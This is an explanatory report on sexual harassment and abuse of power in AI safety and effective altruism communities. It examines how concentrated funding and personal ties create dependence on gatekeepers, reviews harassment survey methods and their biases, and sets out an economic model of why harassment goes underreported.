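# Harassment and Abuse of Power in AI Safety and Effective Altruism Communities

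## How money and jobs move through these communities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and direct money and careers to them. One of its main causes is AI safety, research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The rationalist community, a network that grew up around the website LessWrong and is centred in the San Francisco Bay Area, overlaps with both. Since 2018, people in these communities have publicly reported sexual harassment and abuse of power, and organisations there have responded with bans from events, investigations and new rules. Much of the argument about those responses concerns how careers work in these communities, where introductions, office space, housing and grants often come from people the recipient also knows socially.

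### Three communities that share people

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. It also cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which respondents' average age was 32.4 and 68.8 percent were men. These figures are approximate because people chose whether to respond, but they describe a young and mostly male membership.

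EA has no leader and no spokesperson, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the nearest thing to a central body, but it supports the movement without directing it. CEA runs the main conferences, an online forum and a Community Health team, whose staff take reports about people in the community and can recommend bans from events. CEA can exclude someone from its own conferences, but it cannot fire them from a job with another employer or evict them from a friend's house.

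The rationalist community began around 2006 with a blog, Overcoming Bias. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), a critic with many friends inside these communities, treats EA as one part of a larger whole that includes rationalism, philanthropy, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He thinks the borders between them are so loose that arguing over who belongs is a waste of time. This is an opinion, but the history supports much of it. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the AI safety field goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and EA has heavily influenced it since.

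The AI safety and EA communities overlap only partly. Many AI safety researchers work in universities, government institutes or companies and want no connection to EA. Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, told eNCA that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has for years received much more money from EA than AI has.

Outsiders who study AI safety often note its reliance on personal trust. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks and a heavy reliance on reputation. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a much more hostile paper, describes a dynamic but insular community with overlapping funding networks, which developed mostly outside universities. A doctoral student with a complaint about a supervisor can at least look up which university office deals with complaints, even if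 it does so badly, but a visiting fellow at a small nonprofit may find no such office.

### How a newcomer gets in

80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in EA, publishes a job board that anyone can read. But the people most deeply involved in EA credit personal contacts about as often as 80,000 Hours for bringing them into the community. When asked what has recently helped them have an impact, they credit personal contacts much more often than 80,000 Hours.

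*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, ends with a short directory for beginners. It lists MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair a newcomer with a mentor for a first research project. It also lists institutes, many of which run long fellowships or visitor programmes, as well as conferences and grantmakers. A beginner can work through the directory almost in order. The mentor's recommendation helps them win a fellowship, which gives them a desk among established researchers who know who is hiring and who has money. Each of these mentors and researchers may be a gatekeeper, someone whose opinion decides, formally or not, who gets a grant, a job, an invitation or a recommendation.

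BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation founded in 2022, covers most of that path. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, maintained by the small grantmaking platform Manifund, describes its programmes as of November 2026. BlueDot gives "rapid" grants of up to $20,000 with a fifteen-minute application, and grants of up to $200,000 to people changing careers. It runs a five-day, expenses-paid incubator in San Francisco, is building a campus there for more than 200 people, and introduces some of its grantees to larger funders. One of those funders is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 and transferred its own career-grant programme to BlueDot the following year.

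BlueDot's forms are open to strangers, which makes it easier to approach than most funders. But someone who relies on BlueDot for training, a grant to live on and an introduction to Coefficient could lose all three in one falling-out, even if nobody behaved badly.

Physical space works in a similar way. The Foresight Institute, which makes small grants for AI projects, strongly prefers applicants who will join its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin in person, Manifund notes. Housing is harder to document, because nobody publishes a list of who lives with whom. Friends in the Bay Area have long shared large houses, and some of these also host parties and visiting researchers. (Start-up "hacker houses", where founders live and work at one address, later raised similar worries.)

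### Who pays

Coefficient Giving is the dominant funder in these communities. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

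Manifund compares Coefficient with the rest of the field. Many of its numbers are best guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it counts a second fund. These are the largest entries:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How an applicant reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
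| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Staff find most grants themselves; open calls for some kinds of work |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No route for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Occasional calls, none open in November 2026 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | By email; most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Does not take unsolicited requests |
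| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Open applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 (began in 2026) | $45m | Open applications |

Coefficient gave about 72 percent of the combined total from the thirteen funders on Manifund's list in 2025, and it accounts for about 54 percent of what they expect to give in 2026. If those expectations hold, funding will be less concentrated in 2026.

Some of the funders in the left-hand column share donors. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn supplied the other $34 million. Both men are backing the first round of Lightcone Commons. The donor base may be widening, though. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that more than $200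 million of the money it directed that year, across all its causes, came from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation.

Only six of the thirteen funders take general applications (right-hand column), and together they account for about 8 percent of the money expected in 2026. The field is somewhat more open than this suggests, because Coefficient also runs open calls, including one for training programmes, events and coworking spaces. But newcomers can get most of the money only if a grantmaker has already heard of them.

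AI safety has few grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, says a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, "funding dozens or hundreds of people". A recruitment post may overstate a job's importance, but Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI-focused teams, and a billion dollars divided among them is roughly $23 million each.

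Other funders give individuals wide discretion. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 40 "speculators" each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, and anyone who receives one is guaranteed a place in the next main round. Two of the twelve recommenders in the fund's 2026 round were anonymous, so applicants could not know everyone who had judged them. Anonymity can protect recommenders from lobbying, but it also hides any personal ties to applicants.

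Grantees depend on Coefficient to different degrees. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists repeated donations from Coefficient to the research institute in 2025 and 2026, most recently $22.7 million in October 2026. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, has a wider range of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient.

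More money is coming, much of it from people who built the AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both list on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed. The company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. New donors could loosen Coefficient's hold on the field, or leave it much as it is if they hire the same few advisers to tell them whom to fund.

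### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Funders can have both professional and personal ties to the groups they fund. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, took a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed on its page for the grant that Karnofsky shared a house with people who worked at OpenAI and was engaged to the sister of one of them.

Later reporting in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) agrees that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, while engaged, lived with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI. Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021. The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 and helped found Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. He reports to the chief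 science officer, who is not a family member.

None of this is misconduct. The relationships were lawful and private, and the foundation disclosed them publicly on its own initiative. The grant still draws questions. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* lists among its topics whether Karnofsky regrets the grant, which it dates to 2016.

Disclosure let outsiders take the ties into account when they judged the grant, but it did not loosen them, which is the job of conflict-of-interest rules. Financial ties are easier to cut than ties to a housemate or sister-in-law. According to Manifund, Coefficient said in October 2026 that it will by default donate its stakes in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

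A junior person in these communities may find that her funder's friends include her landlord, her referee and the hosts of the party where she hears about jobs. This dependence is part of what makes abuse easier to commit and harder to report.

### Harassment, abuse of power and safeguarding

Sexual harassment means unwanted sexual attention, sexual coercion, or hostile and demeaning treatment because of someone's sex. A mentor who keeps asking a mentee on dates after she has said no is harassing her, even if he never mentions her career. Hostile and demeaning treatment need not involve sexual interest, so the definition also covers a team that regularly jokes that women cannot do mathematics. Legal definitions are narrower and vary by country, so conduct can be harassment in this sense without breaking any law.

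Abuse of power means using control over someone's money, work, housing or reputation to silence them or get something they would otherwise refuse. It need not be sexual. For example, an employer who also houses a worker might hint that she will lose her room if she talks about unpaid wages. Abuse of power and sexual harassment often occur together, as when a funder implies to an applicant that a grant depends on a date. A consensual relationship between two adults in the same field is neither, although one of them may need to step back from decisions about the other.

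Safeguarding, a term from British charity practice, is the duty to protect people from harm when they come into contact with an organisation, and to act when harm is reported. If a volunteer tells a conference team that a speaker groped her, safeguarding includes making sure she is safe that evening, recording what she said and deciding whether the speaker may stay. The team does not need to establish what happened before making sure she is safe.

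### Allegations, admissions and findings

The evidence behind reported cases comes in three grades.

An allegation is a claim that something happened, which the accused has not accepted and nobody with authority to decide has ruled on. Both an anonymous forum post and a detailed account that a journalist has checked with friends and against old messages can be allegations, though they deserve very different amounts of belief. Calling a claim an allegation means only that it has not been settled, and many allegations are true.

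In an admission, the accused person or organisation publicly acknowledges the conduct. The admission covers only what they said they did. Someone who apologises for making a colleague uncomfortable has not admitted assault.

A formal finding is a conclusion that a court, a tribunal, a regulator or an organisation's own investigation reaches after examining the evidence. Findings vary a lot in quality. A tribunal hears both sides under fixed rules and gives reasons, while an investigator hired by an employer may work in private and release a single paragraph. Findings can also clear people. A settlement is not a finding, because the parties can settle without anybody deciding what happened.

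Many cases never get past the first grade, often because nobody is responsible for deciding them. If a well-known researcher harasses a visiting fellow at a house party, they may not share an employer, and a conference organiser can decide only who attends the conference. Speaking openly is also risky where a handful of funders support most of the field. The person reporting may fear retaliation, meaning harm done to someone because they reported or resisted misconduct, such as no longer being invited to events. So people report anonymously, which makes an investigation difficult and leaves the accused unable to answer in any detail. Or they use a whisper network, in which people privately warn others they trust. These warnings can protect those who hear them, but they leave no record, and newcomers who know nobody are the least likely to hear them.

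An organisation that investigates an allegation may keep the result confidential to protect the person who reported it or to avoid a libel suit. Outsiders who hear the allegation then can't tell whether it was upheld. This is hard on people who told the truth and on anyone a proper inquiry would have cleared.

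## How much harassment surveys of science have found

Most people who experience harassment never make a complaint, so researchers rely on confidential surveys to estimate how common it is. They have surveyed university science for decades. Junior people there, as in AI safety, depend on a few senior people for funding and references. Reported rates range from under 15 percent to more than 60 percent, and much of that variation comes from how researchers asked the question.

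### From court cases to a questionnaire

US courts began to treat sexual harassment as illegal discrimination in the late 1970s, and in 1980 the Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency, ran one of the first large surveys of it. The Board repeated the survey in 1987, 1994 and 2016. According to the National Academies' review *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018), it took scientifically selected samples of federal workers and asked about specific behaviours in the previous 24 months. In 1994, 44 percent of women and 19 percent of men reported at least one of seven behaviours. The early rounds did not ask about sexist remarks with no sexual content, which later research found to be the most common kind of harassment.

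The Board also asked people what they considered sexual harassment. In 1980, 42 percent of men included unwanted sexual remarks at work, and by 2016, 94 percent did. So the share of people answering yes to "were you sexually harassed?" could have risen over those years even if nobody's behaviour changed.

People are also slow to call their own experiences harassment. Similarly, when the psychologist Mary Koss surveyed students about rape, few said they had been raped, but many more reported specific acts that met the legal definition. In 1988 the psychologist Louise Fitzgerald and colleagues created the Sexual Experiences Questionnaire (SEQ), which measures harassment with questions about specific acts and has become the standard instrument.

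The SEQ has three parts, matching the three-part definition of sexual harassment given earlier. Rodríguez-Castro, Fernández-Cendón and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual Harassment and Gender-Based Harassment Among Teaching and Research Staff*, used a 19-item version at a Spanish university. Seven items cover gender harassment, meaning hostile or demeaning treatment because of sex, such as hearing offensive jokes. Five cover unwanted sexual attention, such as attempts to stroke or fondle the respondent. Seven cover sexual coercion, such as a hint that promotion would come faster in return for sex. Respondents rate each item from 0 (never) to 4 (many times). Researchers usually calculate prevalence by counting everyone who reports at least one of the behaviours, even if it happened only once.

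### Why the questionnaire finds more than the direct question

*Reported Incidence Rates of Work-Related Sexual Harassment in the United States* (Ilies, Hauserman and colleagues, 2003) provides the best measure of the gap between how many women say they have been sexually harassed at work and how many report behaviours that could amount to it. The meta-analysis pooled 55 random samples with more than 86,000 respondents in total. On average, 24 percent of women said they had been harassed, while 58 percent reported such behaviours.

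According to the National Academies, the behavioural rate was 69 percent in the military, 58 percent in academia, 46 percent in the private sector and 43 percent in government. The academic rate happens to equal the average for all workplaces. The 24 percent figure covers all workplaces, so it doesn't show how academics would answer if asked directly.

The gap arises mostly because women seldom call gender harassment "sexual harassment". In several studies that the National Academies cite, fewer than 20 percent of the women who had experienced harassing behaviour described it that way. (The averages from Ilies and colleagues would suggest about 40 percent, but they come from different samples.)

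A fair objection to the SEQ is that it counts too much. A woman who reports a single offensive joke counts toward the 58 percent, and Ilies and colleagues write of "potentially harassing behaviors". US law generally requires conduct to be severe or pervasive before it is illegal, so the figure is not the share of women with a legal claim. However, the National Academies point to studies in which women suffered similar psychological and professional harm whether or not they called their experiences sexual harassment. That is a good reason to count experiences women don't label as harassment, though it doesn't make every one of them serious. For most purposes it is best to have both the share of women who report these behaviours and the share who say they were sexually harassed.

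### Field sites

Many scientists train at field sites, where a research team lives and works together, often far from any university office. In this respect, a field site is more like a shared research house than a campus is. Clancy, Nelson and colleagues (2014) studied people's experiences at these sites in the *Survey of Academic Field Experiences (SAFE)*. Between February and May 2013, they posted a link to an online survey on social media and blogs, emailed it to potential respondents, and relied on colleagues to pass it on, a method called snowball sampling. They received 666 responses, 516 of them from women. Nearly half the respondents were anthropologists and about a quarter were archaeologists.

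The researchers asked respondents whether they had ever experienced inappropriate or sexual remarks, comments about physical beauty or cognitive sex differences, or similar jokes at a field site, and classed a yes as harassment. They also asked about unwanted sexual contact, which they classed as assault. They write that the survey avoided the words "harassment" and "assault", but the question about contact includes the phrase "physical sexual harassment", which may have deterred some people who would not have used that term from answering yes.

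| Experienced at a field site | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate remarks | 361 of 512 (71%) | 56 of 138 (41%) |
| Unwanted sexual contact | 131 of 504 (26%) | 8 of 133 (6%) |

Across all respondents, 64 percent reported remarks and 22 percent reported contact. The paper also describes women as 3.5 times more likely than men to report harassment, but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in rates when an experience is common. The women's rate was about 1.7 times the men's.

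Most of the targets were junior. Of the women who reported inappropriate remarks, 84 percent were students or postdoctoral researchers at the time and 2 percent were faculty. In about half of the women's experiences the perpetrator was someone senior to them in the research team, whereas in the men's it was usually a peer. Local people outside the team were responsible for few of the incidents.

About a fifth of those who had experienced harassment knew at the time of an easy way to report it. Seventy-eight people reported harassment, and 14 of them were satisfied with the outcome. Of the 37 who reported assault, 7 were satisfied.

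Clancy and colleagues state that their method cannot show how common harassment is in field science. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, or to receive the link from a friend who knew their story. Others told the researchers they would not take part because it was too painful. The 64 percent figure therefore describes only the people who answered. Citations of the result tend to omit this qualification. For example, *Enabling Fieldwork for All (EFFA) Framework*, a 2026 review of safety in the field, reports it as 64 percent of "scientists".

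### American campuses

For its 2018 report, the National Academies committee looked for surveys that asked about specific behaviours and sampled a defined population. It found two large ones, at the University of Texas System and Penn State University, both using the Sexual Experiences Questionnaire (SEQ). Response rates were respectable for surveys on this subject. At Penn State, 27 percent of the undergraduates who received the survey answered it, as did 41 percent of graduate students on the main campus and 46 percent of students at the College of Medicine.

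The survey results cover only harassment by faculty or staff. At Texas, about 20 percent of women studying science had experienced it, as had over 25 percent in engineering and over 40 percent in medicine. At Penn State, the figures were 33 percent for female undergraduates, 43 percent for female graduate students in all disciplines and 50 percent for female medical students, according to infoDOCKET's *National Academies of Science Releases Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018).

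The committee concluded that 20 to 50 percent of women students and more than half of women faculty and staff encounter sexually harassing conduct in academia. The evidence for students was recent, but the main figure for faculty and staff, 58 percent from Ilies and colleagues, was already 15 years old and drew on even older surveys.

The National Academies did not use the same surveys' data on harassment by other students. The questions covered parties, bars and apartments as well as classrooms, and the answers did not distinguish unwelcome conduct from flirting or joking between friends. A student could report that another student had repeatedly asked her out, but her answers would not show whether she had minded. Anyone surveying a community whose members also live and socialise together would have to solve this problem.

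### Europe, and the largest recent survey

UniSAFE, a project funded by the European Union, ran the largest survey of gender-based violence in European academia. Between January and May 2022, 46 universities and research organisations in 15 countries sent the survey to all their staff and students. *Gender-based violence and its consequences in European Academia* (Lipinsky, Schredl and colleagues, 2022) reports 42,186 responses. The response rate was 3.9 percent overall, 10.5 percent for staff and 2.7 percent for students, which implies that more than a million people did not answer.

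In the UniSAFE survey, 62 percent of respondents had experienced some form of gender-based violence since joining their institution. UniSAFE defines this very broadly. Its category of psychological violence, which 57 percent reported, includes being interrupted or talked over. The rate was 31 percent for sexual harassment and 3 percent for sexual violence. These figures combine men and women.

Of those who had experienced any form of violence, 13 percent reported it. Among those who did not, 47 percent said they were unsure the behaviour was serious enough, and 31 percent had not recognised it as violence at the time. The 13 percent figure includes people whose only experience was a colleague talking over them, so it can't be read as the reporting rate for assault. The report gives no separate rate for sexual harassment or sexual violence.

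A year later, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed more than 5,000 researchers in 117 countries for the L'Oréal Foundation. *Half of women scientists worldwide sexually harassed* (2023) reports that 49 percent of women scientists had personally been harassed at least once during their careers.

The best large study of 2025 or 2026 covers students in England, most of whom are not scientists. The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, attached a voluntary survey on sexual misconduct to the national questionnaire for final-year undergraduates. Its *Sexual misconduct survey 2025* (2025) reports 51,920 responses, a response rate of 12.1 percent. Since becoming students, 24.5 percent of all respondents and 33 percent of women had experienced sexual harassment. In the previous 12 months, 13.3 percent of respondents had. Sexual assault or violence had affected 14.1 percent since they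 became students and 5.4 percent in the past year. Of those harassed in the past year, 13.2 percent made a formal report or complaint to their university. Among those who reported, 47 percent called the process good and 39 percent called it poor.

The Office for Students' *Evaluation of the sexual misconduct survey 2025* (2026) gives the number of respondents as 53,920 in one place and 53,290 in others. The 12.1 percent response rate fits the original figure of 51,920 respondents out of 427,649 eligible students. The discrepancy is too small to affect the results.

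The English survey has an important advantage over UniSAFE because the regulator held records on every eligible student. The regulator could compare students who answered with those who did not, and give more weight to groups that were underrepresented among respondents. The weighting generally lowered the prevalence figures, because the groups that answered most often also tended to report the most harassment.

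Fewer than half of eligible students received an invitation to the English survey, because it appeared only to those who had finished the national questionnaire online. The survey left out postgraduates, whom the evaluation describes as a potentially higher-risk group, and anyone who had dropped out before the final year, perhaps because of harassment. It also asked only about unwanted behaviour "of a sexual nature", so it would not count sexist remarks about women's abilities, which the SEQ does. This difference alone would make the English figures lower than the American ones.

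### Time windows and mixed categories

The rate a survey finds depends on the period it covers. When the same students in the English survey answered the same questions, the rate was nearly twice as high for their whole time at university as for the past year. The L'Oréal survey covered whole careers, which for some respondents means decades. Longer periods catch more incidents, but people forget the minor ones, and some of what they remember happened at a previous workplace. UniSAFE found violence of some kind among 73 percent of staff and 58 percent of students, and part of the difference may be that staff stay longer.

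A harassment rate can also hide how much the incidents varied in seriousness. In a 2016 survey of 525 graduate students, which the National Academies cite, 38 percent of women and 23 percent of men had experienced harassment by faculty or staff. Sexist or sexually offensive language, gestures or pictures made up 59 percent of the harassment experiences, unwanted touching 5 percent, and bribes or threats 3.5 percent.

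In a 2016 national survey in Australia, 51 percent of students reported harassment in that year alone, according to *A Comparative Account of Institutional Approaches to Addressing Campus-Based Sexual Violence*. The Office for Students, in *OfS publishes expanded analysis of its research into students experiences*, cites another Australian survey in which one in six students had experienced harassment since starting university. The second figure is about a third of the first even though it covers a longer period, so the surveys must have counted different things or reached different people.

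### What a 10 percent response rate can do

Suppose a community has 1,000 women, of whom 200 (20 percent) have experienced harassment. If a researcher surveys all 1,000 and 100 answer (a 10 percent response rate), the harassment rate the survey finds depends on which 100 answered.

| Who is likelier to answer | Answers from the 200 with experience of harassment | Answers from the other 800 | Rate in the survey |
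|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Women with experience of harassment | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Women without it | 10 | 90 | 10% |

A survey's measured rate will be double the true rate if women who have experienced harassment are about 2.7 times as likely to answer as other women. That is easy to imagine if the subject matters to them and does not interest the others. The measured rate will be half the true rate if they are a little less than half as likely to answer, perhaps because they fear someone will identify them.

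A survey's margin of error does not account for bias from people choosing whether to answer, because it covers only the chance variation in a random sample. Suppose 40 percent of 100 respondents report harassment when the true rate is 20 percent. The margin of error would give a range of about 30 to 50 percent, which excludes the true rate. Rodríguez-Castro and colleagues calculate a margin of about 4 points for their survey of a Spanish university, which 27 percent of staff answered, but they warn that their sample does not represent all the university's staff.

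A high response rate limits the bias from nonresponse. If 900 of the 1,000 women answered, the survey's result would be between 11 and 22 percent, no matter which 100 didn't answer.

The 2016 Australian survey went to 319,959 students, of whom 30,930 (9.7 percent) answered, according to UNSW's *National Student Safety Survey*. If none of the students who didn't answer had experienced harassment, the true rate among those invited would be about 5 percent instead of 51. That is implausible, but the survey's data alone cannot rule it out.

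In practice, surveys may be more likely to overestimate harassment than to underestimate it. The English regulator's weighting lowered its figures, and its 2025 results were also somewhat lower than those of two smaller English studies published in 2024, as Wonkhe's *What OfS data on harassment and sexual misconduct doesn't tell us* notes. But weighting corrects only for recorded characteristics, such as age and sex, so it can't correct for people's reluctance to describe a painful experience.

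### Comparing two communities

Figures from different surveys cannot show whether AI safety has more harassment than, say, academic biology. Researchers would have to ask both communities the same behavioural questions about the same period, preferably the past 12 months, and report the results separately for remarks, unwanted advances, coercion and assault.

They would also need the same rule about which locations count. In the English survey, 58 percent of the students who did not place their incidents in a university setting said that at least one had involved someone connected with their university. A survey limited to official events would miss these. In a community where funders and applicants meet at house parties, it might miss most of the relevant incidents.

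Women and men need separate figures because a combined rate depends on the share of women in the workforce. At the 1994 federal rates of 44 percent for women and 19 percent for men, a workforce that was half women would have a combined rate of 31.5 percent. One that was 30 percent women, close to the share in EA, would have a combined rate of 26.5 percent and look safer, although women in both faced the same risk.

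The hardest condition to meet is a list of members, which EA and AI safety do not have. A university has a list of its staff and students, so a researcher can draw a random sample, follow up with people who do not reply and compare them with those who do. A researcher could assemble a list for EA and AI safety from conference registrations, fellowships and grants, but it would have to include former members, or the survey would miss people who left because of harassment. The National Academies also advise putting the questions inside a broader survey on working life and keeping "sexual harassment" out of the title, so that the subject does not affect who responds.

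Communities may differ in what their members notice and are willing to disclose. GESIS's *Numbers or Norms?* summarises a later analysis of the UniSAFE data, which found that institutional norms and the share of women in university management influenced how people perceived and disclosed violence. A community that talks openly about harassment could therefore record more of it than one that doesn't. Specific behavioural questions reduce this effect but don't remove it.

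Finally, the survey has to be big enough. A researcher would need random samples of about 1,100 women from each community to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 20 and 25 percent, and that may be more women than can be recruited in AI safety. If the rates were 20 and 40 percent, about 80 women from each would be enough.

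## Why dependence on gatekeepers raises the risk

Until researchers put the same questions to people in AI safety and in other fields, the case that AI safety and EA carry an unusual risk of harassment has to rest on how people there find work and money. The argument has four premises:

1. A few people control access to grants, jobs and invitations.
2. Many of them are friends, housemates or partners of the people who need that access.
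3. Reporting one of them can therefore cost someone more than one job.
4. Nobody has authority over the whole community, so some complaints have nowhere to go and some retaliation goes unchecked.

If all this is true, people will report less often, and someone inclined to harass will have less to fear. Some of these premises have much better evidence than others. The argument also depends on less reporting leading to more harassment, which needs separate evidence.

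### From silence to harassment

Organisational climate is what members believe will happen if they report harassment, especially whether the organisation tolerates it. The National Academies describe a bad climate as one where members believe that complaining is risky, that offenders go unpunished, and that nobody will take a complaint seriously. They cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Willness, Steel and Lee of 41 studies with nearly 70,000 respondents, which found that a climate of tolerance predicted workplace harassment better than any other factor.

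These are correlations, and the cause could run either way. A woman who reported harassment and saw no action taken may describe her workplace as tolerant of harassment for that reason. Experiments avoid this problem. In a 1993 experiment, college men who had said they would be willing to coerce women sexually were more likely to exploit a female trainee if they had seen an authority figure do so. People may behave differently in a laboratory than at work, but the result supports the idea that people inclined to harass are more likely to do so when those in charge allow it.

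### Control over access

A few people have more control over access to funding than to jobs. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, while AI companies, universities and government institutes all hire safety researchers. Someone with a permanent post at one of these employers doesn't need a grant. Newcomers and the staff of small nonprofits depend most on gatekeepers.

Universities also concentrate power. According to a National Academies committee, a graduate student's adviser often controls her research project, training and funding, and the two may spend long hours alone together. If the adviser is a star who attracts large grants, students are more likely to expect that speaking up will hurt their careers. Women faculty who had experienced harassment told the committee's interviewers that colleagues often knew who the harassers were. These colleagues warned the women, often adding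 that it was pointless to try to do anything about it.

An AI safety fellow who has a mentor for a few months depends less on that mentor than a doctoral student depends on an adviser, but she depends more on a circle of people who know one another. She can change mentors fairly easily, but her new mentor may be a friend of the previous one.

### Friends who make decisions

Jo Freeman's *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* is the classic account of how friends come to run a group that has no official leaders. Freeman, an American feminist writer, wrote it around 1970 for the women's liberation movement, where many groups rejected leaders and formal rules on principle.

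Freeman argues that every group has a structure and can choose only whether to have a formal one. Without a formal structure, members who are already friends discuss the group's business and consult each other on decisions, which gives them more power than other members. Freeman calls these friends an elite, meaning a small group with power over a larger one to which it belongs, usually without being answerable to it. They have not conspired, and most would be friends anyway. But unless the group sets up other channels of communication, theirs is the only one. Members who believe that nobody is in charge cannot limit what the elite does. Freeman's remedy is to make the rules for decisions explicit and open to everyone. The friendships will continue, but other members gain some means of challenging the elite.

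Freeman's analysis of structureless groups fits the space between EA and AI safety organisations. The organisations themselves have boards, managers and application forms, but no rule governs who comes to dinner with a visiting funder, or whose name comes up when a grantmaker asks around for promising people.

Suppose a grantmaker's housemate harasses a guest at a party, and she complains. The grantmaker hears the housemate's version and decides she is probably difficult. Six months later, someone asks him to suggest candidates for a fellowship, and he leaves her out. He doesn't intend to punish anyone, but the effect is still retaliation. She will never learn that he could have recommended her, and an investigator would find no record of the omission.

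Nobody has measured how often gatekeepers in AI safety live with, date or socialise with the people who depend on them. Open Philanthropy disclosed such ties when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, so they can occur at the top of the field, but one set of lawful, disclosed relationships is little evidence of how common they are at lower levels.

Commitment to a cause may make people more tolerant of bad treatment. In *Understanding Contemporary Forms of Exploitation* (2020), by the psychologists Jae Yun Kim, Troy Campbell and colleagues, participants judged situations in which managers treated workers badly, for example by expecting unpaid overtime or giving them demeaning tasks outside their job. Participants found this more acceptable when they thought the worker was passionate about the work, and they tended to assume that such a worker would have volunteered anyway and that the work was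 its own reward. Many people in AI safety believe they are helping to prevent a catastrophe, so their friends and employers may make the same assumptions about them. The experiments covered only workload and demeaning tasks, so we can only guess whether people excuse sexual harassment in the same way.

### What a report costs

In anonymous surveys, at least 1 in 28 American workers say they experienced sexual harassment at work in the past year. Only 1 in 11,000 workers files a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022; final version in the *American Economic Review*, March 2026) tests whether fear of losing a job explains part of the gap.

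They model the decision as a comparison of gains and losses. In simplified notation, a worker reports if

p × C + (1 − r) × p × H ≥ r × (W − H − V)

Here p is the chance that her complaint succeeds, C is the compensation she would get, and H is the harm the harassment does her, expressed in money. The chance that her employer fires her for complaining is r, W is her pay, and V is her expected income if fired, from a new job or unemployment benefits. When jobs are scarce or benefits fall, V falls, and it takes worse harassment to make reporting worth the risk.

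Researchers cannot count complaints that workers never file, so Dahl and Knepper examined the strength of those they did file. If frightened workers drop their weaker cases first, the remaining cases should be stronger on average. Dahl and Knepper measured the share of sexual harassment charges filed with the EEOC between 2000 and 2016 that had "merit", meaning that the worker received a settlement or other benefits, or that the agency found reasonable cause.

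The share of charges with merit rose by 0.5 to 0.7 percent for each percentage point that unemployment rose in the worker's state and industry. Even a five-point rise in unemployment would therefore add only about 3 percent. North Carolina's 2013 cut to unemployment benefits had a much larger effect. The state halved the maximum a person could claim, from about $14,000 to $7,000, and the share of charges with merit then rose by 7 percentage points, or more than 30 percent, relative to nearby states that had not changed their benefits.

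The method assumes that the EEOC judged cases by the same standard in good and bad economic times, and that harassment did not become more severe for some unrelated reason. One of the two tests covers only North Carolina. Still, both tests support the same conclusion, and a cut in benefits is unlikely to have changed how well employers could defend themselves.

People who do file often say their employer punished them for it. Complainants alleged retaliation in 64 percent of harassment charges, compared with 31 percent of other discrimination charges. These are allegations, and they come only from people who filed with a federal agency.

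Dahl and Knepper studied unemployment and benefits, not fields in which most employers share a funder. Equitable Growth, a research organisation, says that high unemployment and a shortage of alternative employers can both worsen the fear of retaliation, and both lower V in the model. But many AI safety researchers could earn more at an ordinary technology company than at a nonprofit. If a grantmaker shuts one of them out, she may lose no income. She still loses the work she wanted to do, perhaps after moving countries for it, and the model doesn't include that loss.

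### One employer in ten, or eight

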